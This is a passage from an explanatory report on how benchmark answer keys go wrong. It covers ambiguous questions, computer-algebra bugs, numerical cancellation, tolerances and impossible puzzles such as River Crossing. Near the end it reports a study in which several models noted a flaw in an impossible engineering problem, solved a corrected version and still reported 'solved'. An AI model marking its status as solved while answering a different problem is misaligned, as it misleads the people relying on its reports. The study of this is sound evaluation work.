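A model's own errors can also leave the final answer unchanged. In a RuleArena tax problem, Google's Gemma 4 31B added five credits and got $8,841 instead of $7,841. Both totals exceeded the $6,382 tax, so line 22 was zero either way, and the model's final refund matched the corrected reference.

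### Conventions that only the code contains

A script and a model can give different correct answers if the question leaves a choice open. Problem 74 in SciCode is to compute a QR factorisation, which writes a matrix A as a product QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, and R has only zeros below its diagonal. The Householder method builds R by applying reflections, each of which sets the entries below the diagonal in one column to zero.

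Two reflections are enough for a 3-by-3 matrix. A third would act only on the number in the bottom right corner, where there is nothing left to clear, so it would just flip the signs of that number and of the last column of Q. The two changes cancel in the product, so both factorizations are valid, just as 5 equals both 1 × 5 and (−1) × (−5).

The text of a SciCode problem on QR factorization did not specify whether to apply the last reflection. The reference code applied it and got −1.498 in the corner of R. A solver who stopped after two reflections would get +1.498 and fail, although Hu and colleagues note that both conventions are valid. They fixed the problem by specifying the convention in the text. Another fix would be a checker that tests whether Q and R have the required form and multiply to A, since it would accept either sign.

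Unstated conventions were the largest group of scientific defects in their audit. One entropy problem didn't specify the base of the logarithm, so the answer could be in bits or in nats, and the value in nats is about 0.69 times the value in bits. Another problem was worded as a request for the potential energy of two layers of graphene, but the stored answer was the average energy per atom. The person who wrote the code may not realize they made an assumption, and an expert in the same field may make the same one and not notice that the text omits it.

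### When the text permits two answers

It can be hard to tell whether a script is at fault, as RuleArena's airline problems show. A script computes the total cost of a trip from the ticket price and the baggage rules. In one problem, a first-class passenger checks four bags and two of them qualify for the free allowance, but the rules do not make clear which two. The trip costs $1,019 if bags 2 and 3 get the allowance, and $949 if bags 2 and 5 do. Bag 5 weighs 69 pounds, and free status raises its weight limit from 50 to 70 pounds, which cuts its surcharge from $100 to $30. The script gives the allowance to the bags that save the most, so its answer is $949.

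Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, found the same ambiguity when they translated the policy into formal logic. Their solver returned two or three permissible answers for 94 of the 300 airline cases. After they added a rule to choose the lowest cost, their best configuration reached an accuracy of 1.00 against the benchmark's answers. This suggests that the benchmark's answers follow a lowest-cost convention.

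Rejecting $1,019 is a false rejection, because the benchmark is supposed to test whether a model can apply the written rules, and that answer breaks none of them. The script's answer is also permissible, so the fault lies in the question. Even if any sensible passenger would want the cheaper arrangement, the model would have to guess an objective that the builders could have stated in one sentence.

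In the tax case, by contrast, the script is wrong, because the form allows only zero on line 22. A script can also be wrong when the question is incomplete. The Arizona bankruptcy question never states outright that the debtors are married, but the reference answers for the car and the jacket cannot both be right, whether one counts one person or two. To decide where the fault lies, a reviewer therefore has to work out every answer the text permits before looking at the script's answer.

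Formal logic can help list those answers, but only if the translation is faithful. Nair and colleagues got exactly one answer for each of the 300 tax cases, but only 31% of them matched the benchmark's references. They acknowledge that their translations have gaps. A single answer in the formal version doesn't prove that the original text has only one, or that the formal answer is correct.

Sometimes the ambiguity is deliberate. SOP-Bench, a benchmark built on companies' operating procedures, includes a policy on fake web traffic. The default for medium-risk accounts is suspension, but an investigator may choose a warning instead. The stored answers for these accounts are 50 suspensions and 39 warnings. A builder could accept both actions, which would respect the policy but no longer test the choice between them, or write a stricter policy, which would change the task.

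Another SOP-Bench policy, on the abuse of referral schemes, originally required the reader to act on the category with the highest score. For one account, "No Violation" had four points and a category requiring closure had three, so the right action was to do nothing, but the stored answer was to close the account. The maintainers amended the policy to give closure priority and left the stored answers unchanged. Xiao and Cai confirmed that all 200 answers now match the policy. A model that read the old version and answered "no action" was right, so grading its saved answer against the new policy would wrongly mark it incorrect.

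## Errors from algebra software, numerical methods and software versions

A script can contain the right formula and still produce a wrong reference answer, because the software that rewrites, approximates or evaluates the formula can introduce errors. Much of the evidence on these errors comes from mathematical research and engineering rather than benchmarks, but answer-key scripts rely on the same kinds of software.

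### Lost assumptions and branches

Algebra software simplifies formulas by applying rules, and many rules hold only for some values. For example, the rule √(x²) = x fails for negative numbers. At x = −1/2, the square is 1/4, and its square root is 1/2. *FunGrim* (Johansson, 2020) describes an online library of about 2,600 formulas and a program that tests formulas on pseudorandom values. In a demonstration, this rule passes the test at 0, 1/2, √2, π and 1, then fails at −1/2.

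Script authors often declare a SymPy variable positive to get tidier results, but this can make an oracle script return a wrong answer. SymPy immediately simplifies √(x²) to x, but the script can still substitute −0.5 for x later. If the question is how far a bead at position x on a wire is from the origin, the script would then return −0.5 instead of 0.5.

The order of substitution can matter too. Consider this infinite sum, a special case of a hypergeometric function:

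1 + a/b + a(a+1) / (2b(b+1)) + …

If an algebra system first sets b equal to a, every a cancels and the sum is 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + … = e, whatever a is. If it first sets a to −1, every term after the second contains the factor a + 1 = 0, so the sum is 1 − 1/b, which is 2 at b = −1. Johansson used these two orders of substitution to make Mathematica "prove" that e = 2, and reported that SymPy had the same problem.

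People who enter formulas by hand also forget conditions. Johansson's first full test run found errors in 24 of 2,618 entries. Four formulas were mathematically wrong and six had the wrong conditions. One identity, for example, holds only for x ≥ 1/e, but its entry allowed x ≥ −1/e. Later improvements to the test program exposed a similar number of further errors.

Some functions have several valid values for the same input, and software has to choose one. The cotangent repeats every π, so many angles have a cotangent of −1/2. *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions* (Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues, 2022) points out that Maple returns about 2.03 for the inverse cotangent of −1/2, while Mathematica returns about −1.11. Both values are valid, but if a builder computes the reference answer in one system and a model uses the other's convention, the answers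 will differ by π. The comparator will then reject a correct answer unless the question specifies the range.

### Bugs in algebra systems

Algebra systems sometimes return wrong answers even when the calculation needs no rounding. The determinant of a square matrix, a single number computed from its entries, can be calculated exactly if the entries are whole numbers. Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013), in *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, found that Mathematica got some of these determinants badly wrong. For one 14-by-14 matrix of very large integers, it returned about −3.3 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ the first time and −8.2 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ the second. Maple and Sage both gave 2.0 × 10⁹⁷⁶², so Mathematica's answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large.

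The three mathematicians were looking for counterexamples to their own conjectures. One of them found some with Mathematica, but another checked them in Maple and found that they were not counterexamples. Mathematica then also produced false counterexamples to a theorem that Karlin and Szegő proved in 1961.

Wolfram has since fixed the bug in Mathematica. Lichtblau (2014) gave a personal account from inside the company in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems*, an online discussion of the case. Developers traced the first reported example to a typo and corrected it in version 10.0.0. The typo had hidden a deeper fault, which they learned about in August 2014 and repaired in version 10.0.2. A benchmark could still contain wrong determinants if its builders computed them with an affected version and stored the results.

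Lichtblau also explained three wrong integrals. For one of them, Mathematica found an antiderivative, subtracted its values at the two ends of the range, and missed a singularity in between. A smaller example, worked by hand, shows how this goes wrong. One antiderivative of 1/(2 + cos x) is

(2/√3) × arctan(tan(x/2) / √3)

The function 1/(2 + cos x) is always positive, and its integral from 0 to 2π is 2π/√3, or about 3.63. Subtracting the antiderivative's endpoint values gives 0 instead, because the antiderivative is 0 at both endpoints and the subtraction doesn't account for its jump at x = π.

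Mathematica gave the right formula but the wrong condition for another integral, that of e^(−pt) sinh³ t from zero to infinity. Its condition was that p lies between 0 and 1, but the integral converges only when p is greater than 3. A template author who trusted Mathematica's condition and drew p = 0.5 would get a reference answer of 0.91 for an integral that is infinite.

Sage also had a determinant bug, but it was easier to notice because the computation never finished, so a time limit would expose it. *Beyond the Black Box* (Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher, 2016) describes a release in which two routines kept calling each other when computing determinants of matrices with 51 to 63 rows. The repair added a test that computes the determinants of a random matrix A and of A², then checks that the second is the square of the first. This holds for every square matrix, so the test needs no known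 answer.

Greiner-Petter and colleagues looked for disagreements on a larger scale by translating equations from the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work maintained by the US standards agency NIST, into the languages of Maple and Mathematica. They then used each system to check whether the two sides of each equation were equal, first by simplification and then numerically. Mathematica confirmed 1,235 of 4,713 translated equations by simplification and another 784 numerically, while 1,784 failed the numerical test. These failures usually occurred because the library's machine-readable records omitted a condition or a test value fell on the wrong branch of a function, rather than because of bugs.

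The comparison did expose some real faults. For example, Mathematica added a spurious ln z to the integral of e^(−t)/t from z to infinity when its default option of attaching conditions to such results was switched off. The extra term is zero at z = 1, so the answer there is correct, but at z = 2 the result is 0.742 instead of 0.049. Replaying a template whose original question used z = 1 would not reveal the error.

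*Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (Padhi, 2026) provides more recent evidence. Padhi worked on research problems with Anthropic's model Claude, which wrote the code, and ran each new tool on a solved problem before trusting it on an open one. In one case, a routine in an algebra library failed on the library's own documented examples. In another, a sign error in the project's code corrupted two days of output. The results were off by exactly twice a known term, as happens when a program adds a term it should subtract.

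Two of Padhi's other errors came from converting between number types. In one, floating-point division corrupted a matrix's entries, and the solver reported that no solution existed. In the other, code that expected whole numbers dropped the fractional parts of coefficients such as 1/2, so a correct formula failed its own check. Padhi writes that comparison with an independently known quantity, not inspection, exposed every recorded error.

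### Wrong roots and lost digits

Many equations have no convenient exact solution, so scripts use a root finder, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. If an equation has several solutions, the guess determines which one the script returns.

Suppose a template asks when a ball thrown upwards first reaches a height of 15 m. With a launch speed of v and gravity rounded to 10 m/s², the time t satisfies vt − 5t² = 15. Newton's method, a standard root finder, replaces the curve at the current guess with a straight line of the same slope, solves for that line, and repeats. If the script always starts from 2.5 seconds, it gives these results:

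| Launch speed (m/s) | Times at 15 m (s) | Script returns |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.55 and 5.45 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 0.70 and 4.30 | crash (division by zero) |
| 20 | 1 and 3 | 3 |

If the original question used 30 m/s, replay would succeed. A runtime check would catch the crash at 25 m/s, where the slope at the starting guess is zero. At 20 m/s the script returns 3 seconds, which is when the ball passes 15 m on the way down. Substituting 3 into the equation doesn't reveal the mistake, because 3 is a solution. The script needs to find both roots and return the smaller.

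Cancellation is a different problem. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits. When a script subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the leading digits disappear and the rounding errors can make up much of what remains. Take the relativistic formula for the kinetic energy of a mass m at speed v:

energy = mc² × (γ − 1), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

A script that computes kinetic energy as (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), works well for particles near the speed of light, c. But for a 1 kg object at 30 m/s, γ exceeds 1 by only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and in double-precision arithmetic the script returns 459 J instead of 450 J. At 1 m/s, it returns zero instead of 0.5 J. The script's author can avoid subtracting 1 from γ by replacing γ − 1 with the algebraically identical (v²/c²)/(s(1 + s)), where s = √(1 − v²/c²).

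Cancellation can also make a numerical estimate less accurate when using a smaller step. One problem in *ASyMOB*, a symbolic mathematics benchmark (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2026), is to find the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x approaches zero. The answer is e^(1/4), or about 1.28403. A script that estimated the limit by substituting small values of x would get 1.28421 at x = 0.1 and 1.28403 at x = 0.001. But at x = 10⁻⁸ the expression in brackets rounds to exactly 1, so the script would return 1.

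### Converging to the wrong equation

Numerical methods for equations in physics usually divide time or space into small steps. To test the result, people often make the steps smaller and check whether the answer stops changing. This is a good test of whether the steps are small enough, but it doesn't detect a wrong equation, because the answer stops changing in that case too.

Imagine a cup of tea at 80°C in a room at 20°C. It cools at a rate, in degrees per minute, of 0.1 times the difference between its temperature and the room's. A script calculates its temperature after ten minutes, and a second version forgets to subtract the room temperature:

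| Number of steps | Correct equation (°C) | Room temperature omitted (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40.92 | 27.89 |
| 20 | 41.51 | 28.68 |
| 40 | 41.79 | 29.06 |
| Limit | 42.07 | 29.43 |

In both columns, doubling the number of steps roughly halves the difference from that column's limit, so the second column gives no sign that its limit is almost 13 degrees too low.

Dovelos (2026), in *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers*, showed the same thing on a realistic problem. The task was to calculate the impedance between an electrode touching heart tissue and a grounded boundary, and the correct answer is 93.95 Ω. Dovelos introduced five one-line bugs into a correct solver, one at a time, and ran each version on grids with spacings of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 mm. In every case the second refinement changed the answer less than half as much as the first, so all five would pass a mesh-refinement study.

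| One-line bug | Impedance (Ω) | Result of the certificate check |
|---|---|---|
| Top boundary insulated instead of grounded | 94.16 | rejected |
| Voltage applied only to the electrode's bottom face | 390.9 | rejected |
| Conductivities of tissue and blood swapped | 136.7 | refuted |
| Weight for distance from the axis missing | 0.393 | refuted |
| Factor of 2π missing from the current | 590.0 | refuted |

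The certificate in the last column consists of a voltage field and a current that conserves charge exactly. A separate checker compares the certificate with a written specification of the physics. "Rejected" means the voltage breaks the specification, for instance at a boundary. If the certificate meets the specification, the energy of the voltage field gives a guaranteed lower bound on the impedance, and the energy of the current gives an upper bound. "Refuted" means the solver's claimed impedance falls outside those bounds, so the checker can detect a wrong answer without needing the correct value.

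A rough plausibility check would have done much worse. Dovelos notes that an order-of-magnitude check would miss four of the five bugs, and the insulated boundary changes the answer by only about 0.2%.

Dovelos also tested three solvers that language models had written from scratch. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the correct solver to which the five bugs were later added. A program by Qwen 3.8, an open-weight model, never solved the equation because it left the boundary voltages out of the system. Its answers still converged, but to a value more than a million times too small. A second Qwen program produced undefined values but exited with code 0, which signals success, so a runtime check of the exit code alone would have passed it.

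Such certificates are harder to build than a mesh-refinement study, and Dovelos demonstrated them on a single steady, linear problem. They also depend on the specification matching the question. If a benchmark's question described a grounded boundary but its specification described an insulated one, the checker could certify the answer to the wrong question.

A numerical answer can also appear to have converged before it has, even when the equation is right. Padhi estimated a constant by extrapolating from the first 110 terms of a sequence and got 0.5212860373. The estimates had risen steadily and seemed to have converged. With 500 terms and a deeper extrapolation, the value was 0.52128605909, so the first estimate was wrong from the eighth significant digit. Padhi trusted the later figure because another extrapolation method, with different assumptions, agreed with it.

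### Random seeds, rounding and library versions

A reference answer may also depend on details that no solver could be expected to reproduce. Most of the documented examples come from SciCode, where people wrote the questions but code generated the stored answers. Hu and colleagues audited it and found 22 defects in which grading depended on random numbers, and 13 tolerances that were too tight.

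A program's random number generator starts from a number called a seed. Fixing the seed makes a program repeatable, but two correct programs can still give different results with the same seed. If one program draws a horizontal and then a vertical position for each particle, while another draws all the horizontal positions first, the particles will end up in different places. One SciCode problem uses random sampling to estimate the lowest energy of a helium atom, and its original test depended on a particular sequence of random numbers. Hu and colleagues replaced it with a test that checks whether the average energy is within 0.05 hartree (the standard unit of energy in atomic physics) of the accepted value.

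In two other problems, the comparison was so strict that a correct program could fail because of rounding. One allowed a relative difference of 10⁻¹⁵, only a few times the gap between neighbouring double-precision numbers. Adding the same terms in a different order could produce a larger difference. In the other problem, the stored value included the rounding error of the original calculation.

A poor test input can have a similar effect. One SciCode test asks for six vectors from the Lanczos method, which builds a series of mutually perpendicular vectors. The original input was so symmetric that only four such vectors existed. The fifth has length zero in exact arithmetic, so a program either fails or magnifies its own rounding errors. Hu and colleagues replaced the input with a less symmetric one that yields all six vectors.

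Software updates can change a script's answer even when the script stays the same. When Hu and colleagues ran SciCode's byte-identical reference code in a modern environment, five subproblems gave values that differed from the stored ones. On four of these five, all four models with results on both the original and corrected benchmarks failed with the old values and passed with the new ones. The models wrote fresh answers for the second test, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but Hu and colleagues conclude that the old values had become unreachable.

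Scores also depend on the environment in which a benchmark runs the models' code. Hu and colleagues graded each answer in two environments, one with numerical libraries from 2024 and one with libraries from 2025, and accepted it if it passed in either. For the four models they analysed, this recovered 7 to 9 of 287 subproblems that had failed in the older environment. Six or seven of those recoveries per model were due to a missing plotting library rather than numerical drift. One problem imports that library, so every step of the problem crashed in the older environment regardless of the submitted code. In another problem, one library produced extended-precision numbers that an older version of a second library could not process.

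These repairs contributed to the much higher scores on the corrected benchmark, but most of the 262 defects did not involve seeds, rounding or software versions.

### Comparing symbolic answers

One reference answer in ASyMOB is ½√x, but Mathematica gives e^(½(log x − 2 log 2)) for the same problem. The two expressions are equivalent. For example, both equal 2 when x = 16.

ASyMOB contains 35,368 problems generated from 100 seed problems. People added symbols such as A and B to each seed and validated the new answers, and programs produced the remaining variants. Shalyt and colleagues compare a model's formula with the reference answer in two ways. First, SymPy subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the difference to zero. Second, they evaluate both formulas at five sets of random variable values and require the results to agree within 0.002%. Answers to indefinite integrals may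 differ by a constant, so for those they check that the difference is the same all five times.

Simplification can fail to show that two equivalent expressions are equal. Shalyt and colleagues made some variants harder by inserting complicated expressions equal to 1, and SymPy failed to simplify two of the five hardest types to 1. A comparator that relied on simplification alone could therefore reject a correct answer containing one of those expressions. It could also accept a wrong answer if the simplification used a rule that was invalid for the question. For example, SymPy reduces √(x²) − x to zero when x is declared positive, even if the question allows negative values.

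Random substitution avoids the need to simplify, but it tests only the numbers drawn. Five positive values would not distinguish √(x²) from x. Values around 20 would not distinguish x from x + e^(−x) either, because the extra term is then only about two billionths. Extreme values can also exceed the range of ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The answer to one ASyMOB variant is e^(838310/4), a number with about 91,000 digits, so a comparator would need higher precision or would have to compare logarithms.

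Greiner-Petter and colleagues tested each variable at up to ten values and still concluded that a small set of points can never give enough confidence to verify a formula. The practical remedy for a benchmark is to use both methods and choose test values from the whole range the question permits, including negative numbers and values near any boundary.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance should be wide enough to allow for numerical error in both the reference answer and a correct solution, but narrow enough to reject a real mistake. The right width therefore depends on how the script computes the answer.

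Floating-point answers need a tolerance even when they should be whole numbers, whereas exact fractions need none. Higham (2017), in *The Strange Case of the Determinant of a Matrix of 1s and -1s*, calculated a determinant by multiplying a list of factors and got −839466457497601. Multiplying the same factors in reverse order gave the exact value, −839466457497600. The relative difference is about 10⁻¹⁵, and Higham advises judging such results by relative error, even when they look like integers.

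Answers computed by random sampling need a much wider tolerance. Suppose a script averages 10,000 random values with a standard deviation of 1. Its result has a standard error of 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Two independent correct runs typically differ by about 0.014, because both contain sampling error. A tolerance of 0.001 would reject a correct answer about 94% of the time, whereas 0.05 would almost never reject one.

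But a wide tolerance accepts some wrong answers. In the corrected helium test, the accepted energy is about −2.904 hartree and the tolerance is 0.05. The Hartree–Fock approximation, which treats each electron as moving in the average field of the other, gives about −2.862, so a program that returned this value would pass. To reject the Hartree–Fock value, the benchmark would need a tighter tolerance and enough random samples for a correct program to meet it.

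Builders can estimate a grid-based solver's error by refining the grid, but the estimate needs a safety margin. Dovelos ran FEniCSx, a widely used simulation package, on three grids that were too coarse near the electrode. A standard formula gave an error band from 93.5687 to 93.9499 Ω, which narrowly missed the true value of 93.9503 Ω. A more conservative safety factor widened the band enough to include it.

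The tolerance also determines whether a bug affects scores. If a benchmark used Dovelos's solver with the insulated boundary, the reference answer would be 94.16 Ω instead of 93.95 Ω. A correct answer would still pass with a tolerance of 1% but would be falsely rejected with a tolerance of 0.1%.

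## Impossible or unphysical questions, and the constraint tests that reject them

A script can use the right formula and reliable software and still return nonsense if the numbers in the question describe something impossible. Every word problem depends on some unstated facts. For example, asking when a ball reaches a height of 15 m makes sense only if the ball gets that high. A human author picks a launch speed for which it does, but a generator that changes the speed can pick one that is too low, even though the wording of the question stays the same.

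### A motor with negative resistance

SymPyBench's winch template works only if the motor draws more electrical power than it uses for lifting, because the script treats the difference as heat in the motor's resistance. In one published instance, the motor draws 17.4 A at 114 V and lifts 4,760 N through 7.63 m in 19.2 s. It draws 1,984 W and uses 1,892 W for lifting, which leaves 92 W of heat and gives a resistance of 0.30 Ω.

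Suppose a generator lowers only the current, by 20%, to 13.92 A:

- P_motor = 13.92 × 114 = 1,586.9 W
- P_lift = 4,760 × 7.63 / 19.2 = 1,891.6 W
- R = (1,586.9 − 1,891.6) / 13.92² = −304.7 / 193.8 = −1.57 Ω

The motor now delivers 305 W more than it receives, which violates conservation of energy. This instance is an illustration rather than an item from the dataset, but a 20% change is within the range that SymPyBench typically uses. If the benchmark contained it, a model would get credit for answering −1.57 Ω but not for explaining why no such motor can exist.

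Even a 5% cut in the current makes the question impossible, because at 114 V the motor needs at least 16.6 A to lift this load at this speed. If a generator drew all five inputs independently and uniformly from within 20% of this instance's values, about 44% of the draws would give a negative resistance. The same procedure would be safe around the published instance with a current of 23.7 A, because that motor takes in more than three times the power it uses for lifting. Even the worst combination of 20% changes leaves its resistance positive. Whether a range is safe therefore depends on the values at its centre as well as its width.

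### Five kinds of constraint test

Constraint tests differ in what they examine. The table applies five kinds to the question "When is the ball 15 m up?", asked about a ball thrown upwards. Gravity is rounded to 10 m/s².

| Test | What it requires | Rule for the ball |
|---|---|---|
| Input range | Each value is plausible by itself | Launch speed is between 1 and 50 m/s |
| Sign and size of output | The answer is physically reasonable | Time is positive |
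| Existence | At least one answer exists | Launch speed is at least 17.3 m/s |
| Uniqueness | Only one answer exists | Reject 20 m/s, which gives 1 s and 3 s, unless the question says "first" |
| Solver convergence | The numerical method settles on a value | The estimate stops changing within 50 steps |

The Infinite Problem Generator, which builds physics problems from a library of formulas, uses the first two. Sharan and colleagues have a language model propose a minimum and maximum for every variable, such as a mass above zero or a friction coefficient between 0 and 1. After running the solution code, the system does basic checks on the signs and sizes of the results. For example, it requires times to be positive and flags displacements beyond 10¹⁵ m.

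Input ranges miss many impossible combinations because each range applies to only one value. A current of 13.92 A is ordinary, and so is every other number in the impossible winch question. Sharan and colleagues acknowledge that random values can still produce a car accelerating at 20g. A speed of 60 m/s is plausible for a fast car and 0.3 s is a plausible time, but reaching that speed in that time requires about 20g. In a language-model audit of problems that combine four to six formulas, Sharan and colleagues report mismatches in roughly 4 to 15% of cases, and they warn that random values may violate physical constraints even when the logic is sound.

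A test that the resistance is positive would catch the winch instance with the 20% cut. With a 4% cut, however, the resistance is 0.045 Ω and the instance passes, although the motor would have to turn more than 99% of its electrical power into lifting. The author could instead write a condition that relates the inputs, such as requiring the electrical power to exceed the lifting power by at least a quarter. EngTrace's queue templates similarly require the arrival rate to stay below the service rate. A generator can enforce this by redrawing the values until they comply, or by choosing the service rate first and then drawing a lower arrival rate.

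For grid simulations, Wu and colleagues combine several tests in one admission filter. The simulation must converge and give a plausible result, optimisation tasks must have a feasible solution, and the voltages and network connections must pass sanity checks. The generator discards any item that fails and makes another. The filter applies only to the reference programs, not to the programs that models write.

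Convergence is only indirect evidence that a solution exists. A ball launched at 15 m/s never rises above 11.25 m, so if a question asks when it reaches a greater height, Newton's method jumps around without settling until it reaches the step limit. But a solver can also fail on valid questions if it starts from a poor guess, so a convergence test can reject some of these too.

Puzzles with a finite number of possible answers allow a stronger test. BeyondBench (Srivastava et al.) skips unsolvable instances. For its Sudoku and logic-grid puzzles, it uses a solver that repeatedly removes values that conflict with the puzzle's conditions until it has identified either a single solution or several.

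### The River Crossing dispute

A missing existence test contributed to a public dispute about whether AI models can reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave models four kinds of puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and the researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

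In River Crossing, one of the puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there, and the boat can't cross empty. The boat had two seats for two or three actor-agent pairs and three seats for larger groups. The benchmark's checker was a simulator that tested the model's list of crossings move by move, without a stored reference answer.

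With three seats, six or more pairs cannot cross. The proof is short:

1. If there are agents on both banks, every actor must be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs.
2. When agents first cross, at most three of them fit in the boat. The far bank then holds at most three pairs.
3. Someone has to bring the boat back. Unless all the agents return, which undoes the crossing, the only safe choice is one complete pair. That leaves at most two pairs on the far bank.
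4. Three seats hold only one complete pair, so each further round trip takes one pair over and brings one back. The far bank never has more than two pairs while the boat is on the near side.
5. To finish, all the agents still on the near bank must cross in one trip, so there can be at most three of them. Two pairs plus three pairs is five.

A brute-force search could also have shown this. Six pairs make 12 people, and each person and the boat can be on either of two banks, which gives 2¹³ or 8,192 arrangements. An ordinary computer can search them all almost instantly.

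Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that the study included these impossible cases and scored models as failing them. Lawsen was right to object to this scoring, because no list of moves could have passed. Lawsen also argued that the models received zeros "for correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but this claim has less support, because the comment includes no River Crossing replies in which a model noticed the problem. Shojaee and colleagues also describe filtering out replies that lacked a move list in the requested format, so a reply that simply said "impossible" might have been left out of the analysis rather than scored as zero.

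In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues limited their analysis to fewer than six pairs. They wrote that larger groups need a four-seat boat, which changes the puzzle's structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning. They did not describe the dropped cases as unsolvable. They argued that their main finding still held because most models' performance had already collapsed at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 crossings.

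This reply is sound but incomplete. The impossible cases could only add zeros to the right-hand end of the graph, so they cannot explain failures at three, four or five pairs. But they made the collapse appear to continue at every larger size, and the study had no valid River Crossing evidence for that.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle using only solvable cases. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles with 2 to 100 pairs and two to four seats, running each combination ten times. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats. It also had little trouble with the two-seat puzzles, including the three-pair one on which most of the models Apple tested had collapsed. It did worst with four or five pairs and three seats, and used the most tokens (the pieces of text that models process)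 on those puzzles.

The result with 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a solver has to discover only one simple pattern. With four seats, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, and repeating this gets all 100 pairs over in 197 crossings. The rerun does show that the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty, and that not all reasoning models in 2025 failed at three pairs. But it used a different model from those Apple tested, so it doesn't show how Claude 3.7 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1 would have done on the same cases.

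Newer models have done better. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on River Crossing and eight other puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained stable on River Crossing at every level, while the others, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, often collapsed between levels 2 and 6. The checker accepts only a complete and legal crossing, so any puzzle that one model solved has a solution, and another model's failure on it is a real failure.

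### How models respond to impossible engineering problems

River Crossing included impossible cases by accident. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, created them on purpose. Their main test has 30 pairs of mechanics problems, which programs generated and solved. Each pair consists of a valid problem and a flawed twin that differs in one number or assumption. There are six pairs from each of five families:

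| Problem | What makes the twin impossible |
|---|---|
| Beam with three supports | The load exceeds the one at which the beam collapses |
| Beam resting on a bed that can push but not pull | A gauge shows one end moving down when it must lift |
| Curved strip that snaps to its opposite shape | The curve is too shallow to snap |
| Spinning turbine disk | The speed is above the bursting speed |
| Disk fitted tightly onto a shaft | The problem calls the fit tight after spinning has loosened it |

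A valid instance had to pass seven acceptance gates. Three of them checked that two independent solvers agreed, that the worked solution matched, and that the instance belonged to the category the generator had requested. The other four were constraint tests:

- The instance must be at least 5% away from the point at which the system would change from one type of behaviour to another.
- Each known textbook shortcut must get at least one answer wrong by more than 10%.
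- Alternative readings of the question must give nearly the same answers, to within a third of the grading tolerance.
- A 1% change in any input must change each answer by no more than about 50%.

The winch instance with the 17.4 A current would narrowly fail the 5% rule if going from possible to impossible counts as a change in behaviour, because its electrical power exceeds its lifting power by only 4.9%. It would pass the last gate, because a 1% change in the voltage changes the resistance by about 22%. Yang and Wang also widen the grading tolerance for sensitive answers, and their formula would raise the tolerance for this resistance from 1% to 2.2%, which would allow for the rounding difference between 0.304 and 0.31 Ω.

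Fourteen models received the problems without any warning that some might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve". A reply counted as rejecting the problem if it gave "cannot solve" or left out a required answer. Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Astra and GPT-5.6-Sol rejected all 30 flawed twins. Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 rejected the fewest, with three and two respectively.

The most informative failures came from Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, which together failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. The model stated the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 of them it then solved a corrected version of the problem and reported "solved". One problem gave a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at the end of a beam, although the other data imply that the end lifts by 3.49 mm. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent, ignored it, and returned the correct solution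 for a beam that lifts. Software that reads only the reported status would miss the warning that an engineer would see in the full reply.

Older models made different mistakes. Sonnet 5 took the same gauge reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down. On 14 of the 30 flawed twins, it ran a check that should have revealed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion. Opus 4.8 noted the flaw in eight of its 23 failures, but in five of those eight it still gave numbers for the impossible situation.

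The exact rates are uncertain. Eight of the 12 failures by the three newer models involved the beam on a bed, where ignoring the gauge is a natural way to fix the problem. Language models classified the replies and no human checked the classifications, although separate calculations confirmed which problem the numbers fitted. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed twins in its first three runs but only 12 in a later one. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or the earlier runs had understated its normal variation.

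Changing the answer format had a large effect. In a later test of four Anthropic models, the researchers replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. They did not tell the models to check for flaws.

| Model | Flawed twins rejected, before → after | Valid twins solved, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 |
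| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 |

Opus 5 improved on both measures, but the other three solved fewer valid problems once the format mentioned flaws. Scores on the flawed problems alone would not have shown this decline.

### What the reference answer should be

The impossible winch question has no correct numerical answer. If a generator accidentally produces such a question in a test of physics calculations, the simplest solution is to discard it, as Wu et al. and Srivastava et al. do. The benchmark then does not measure whether models notice impossible questions.

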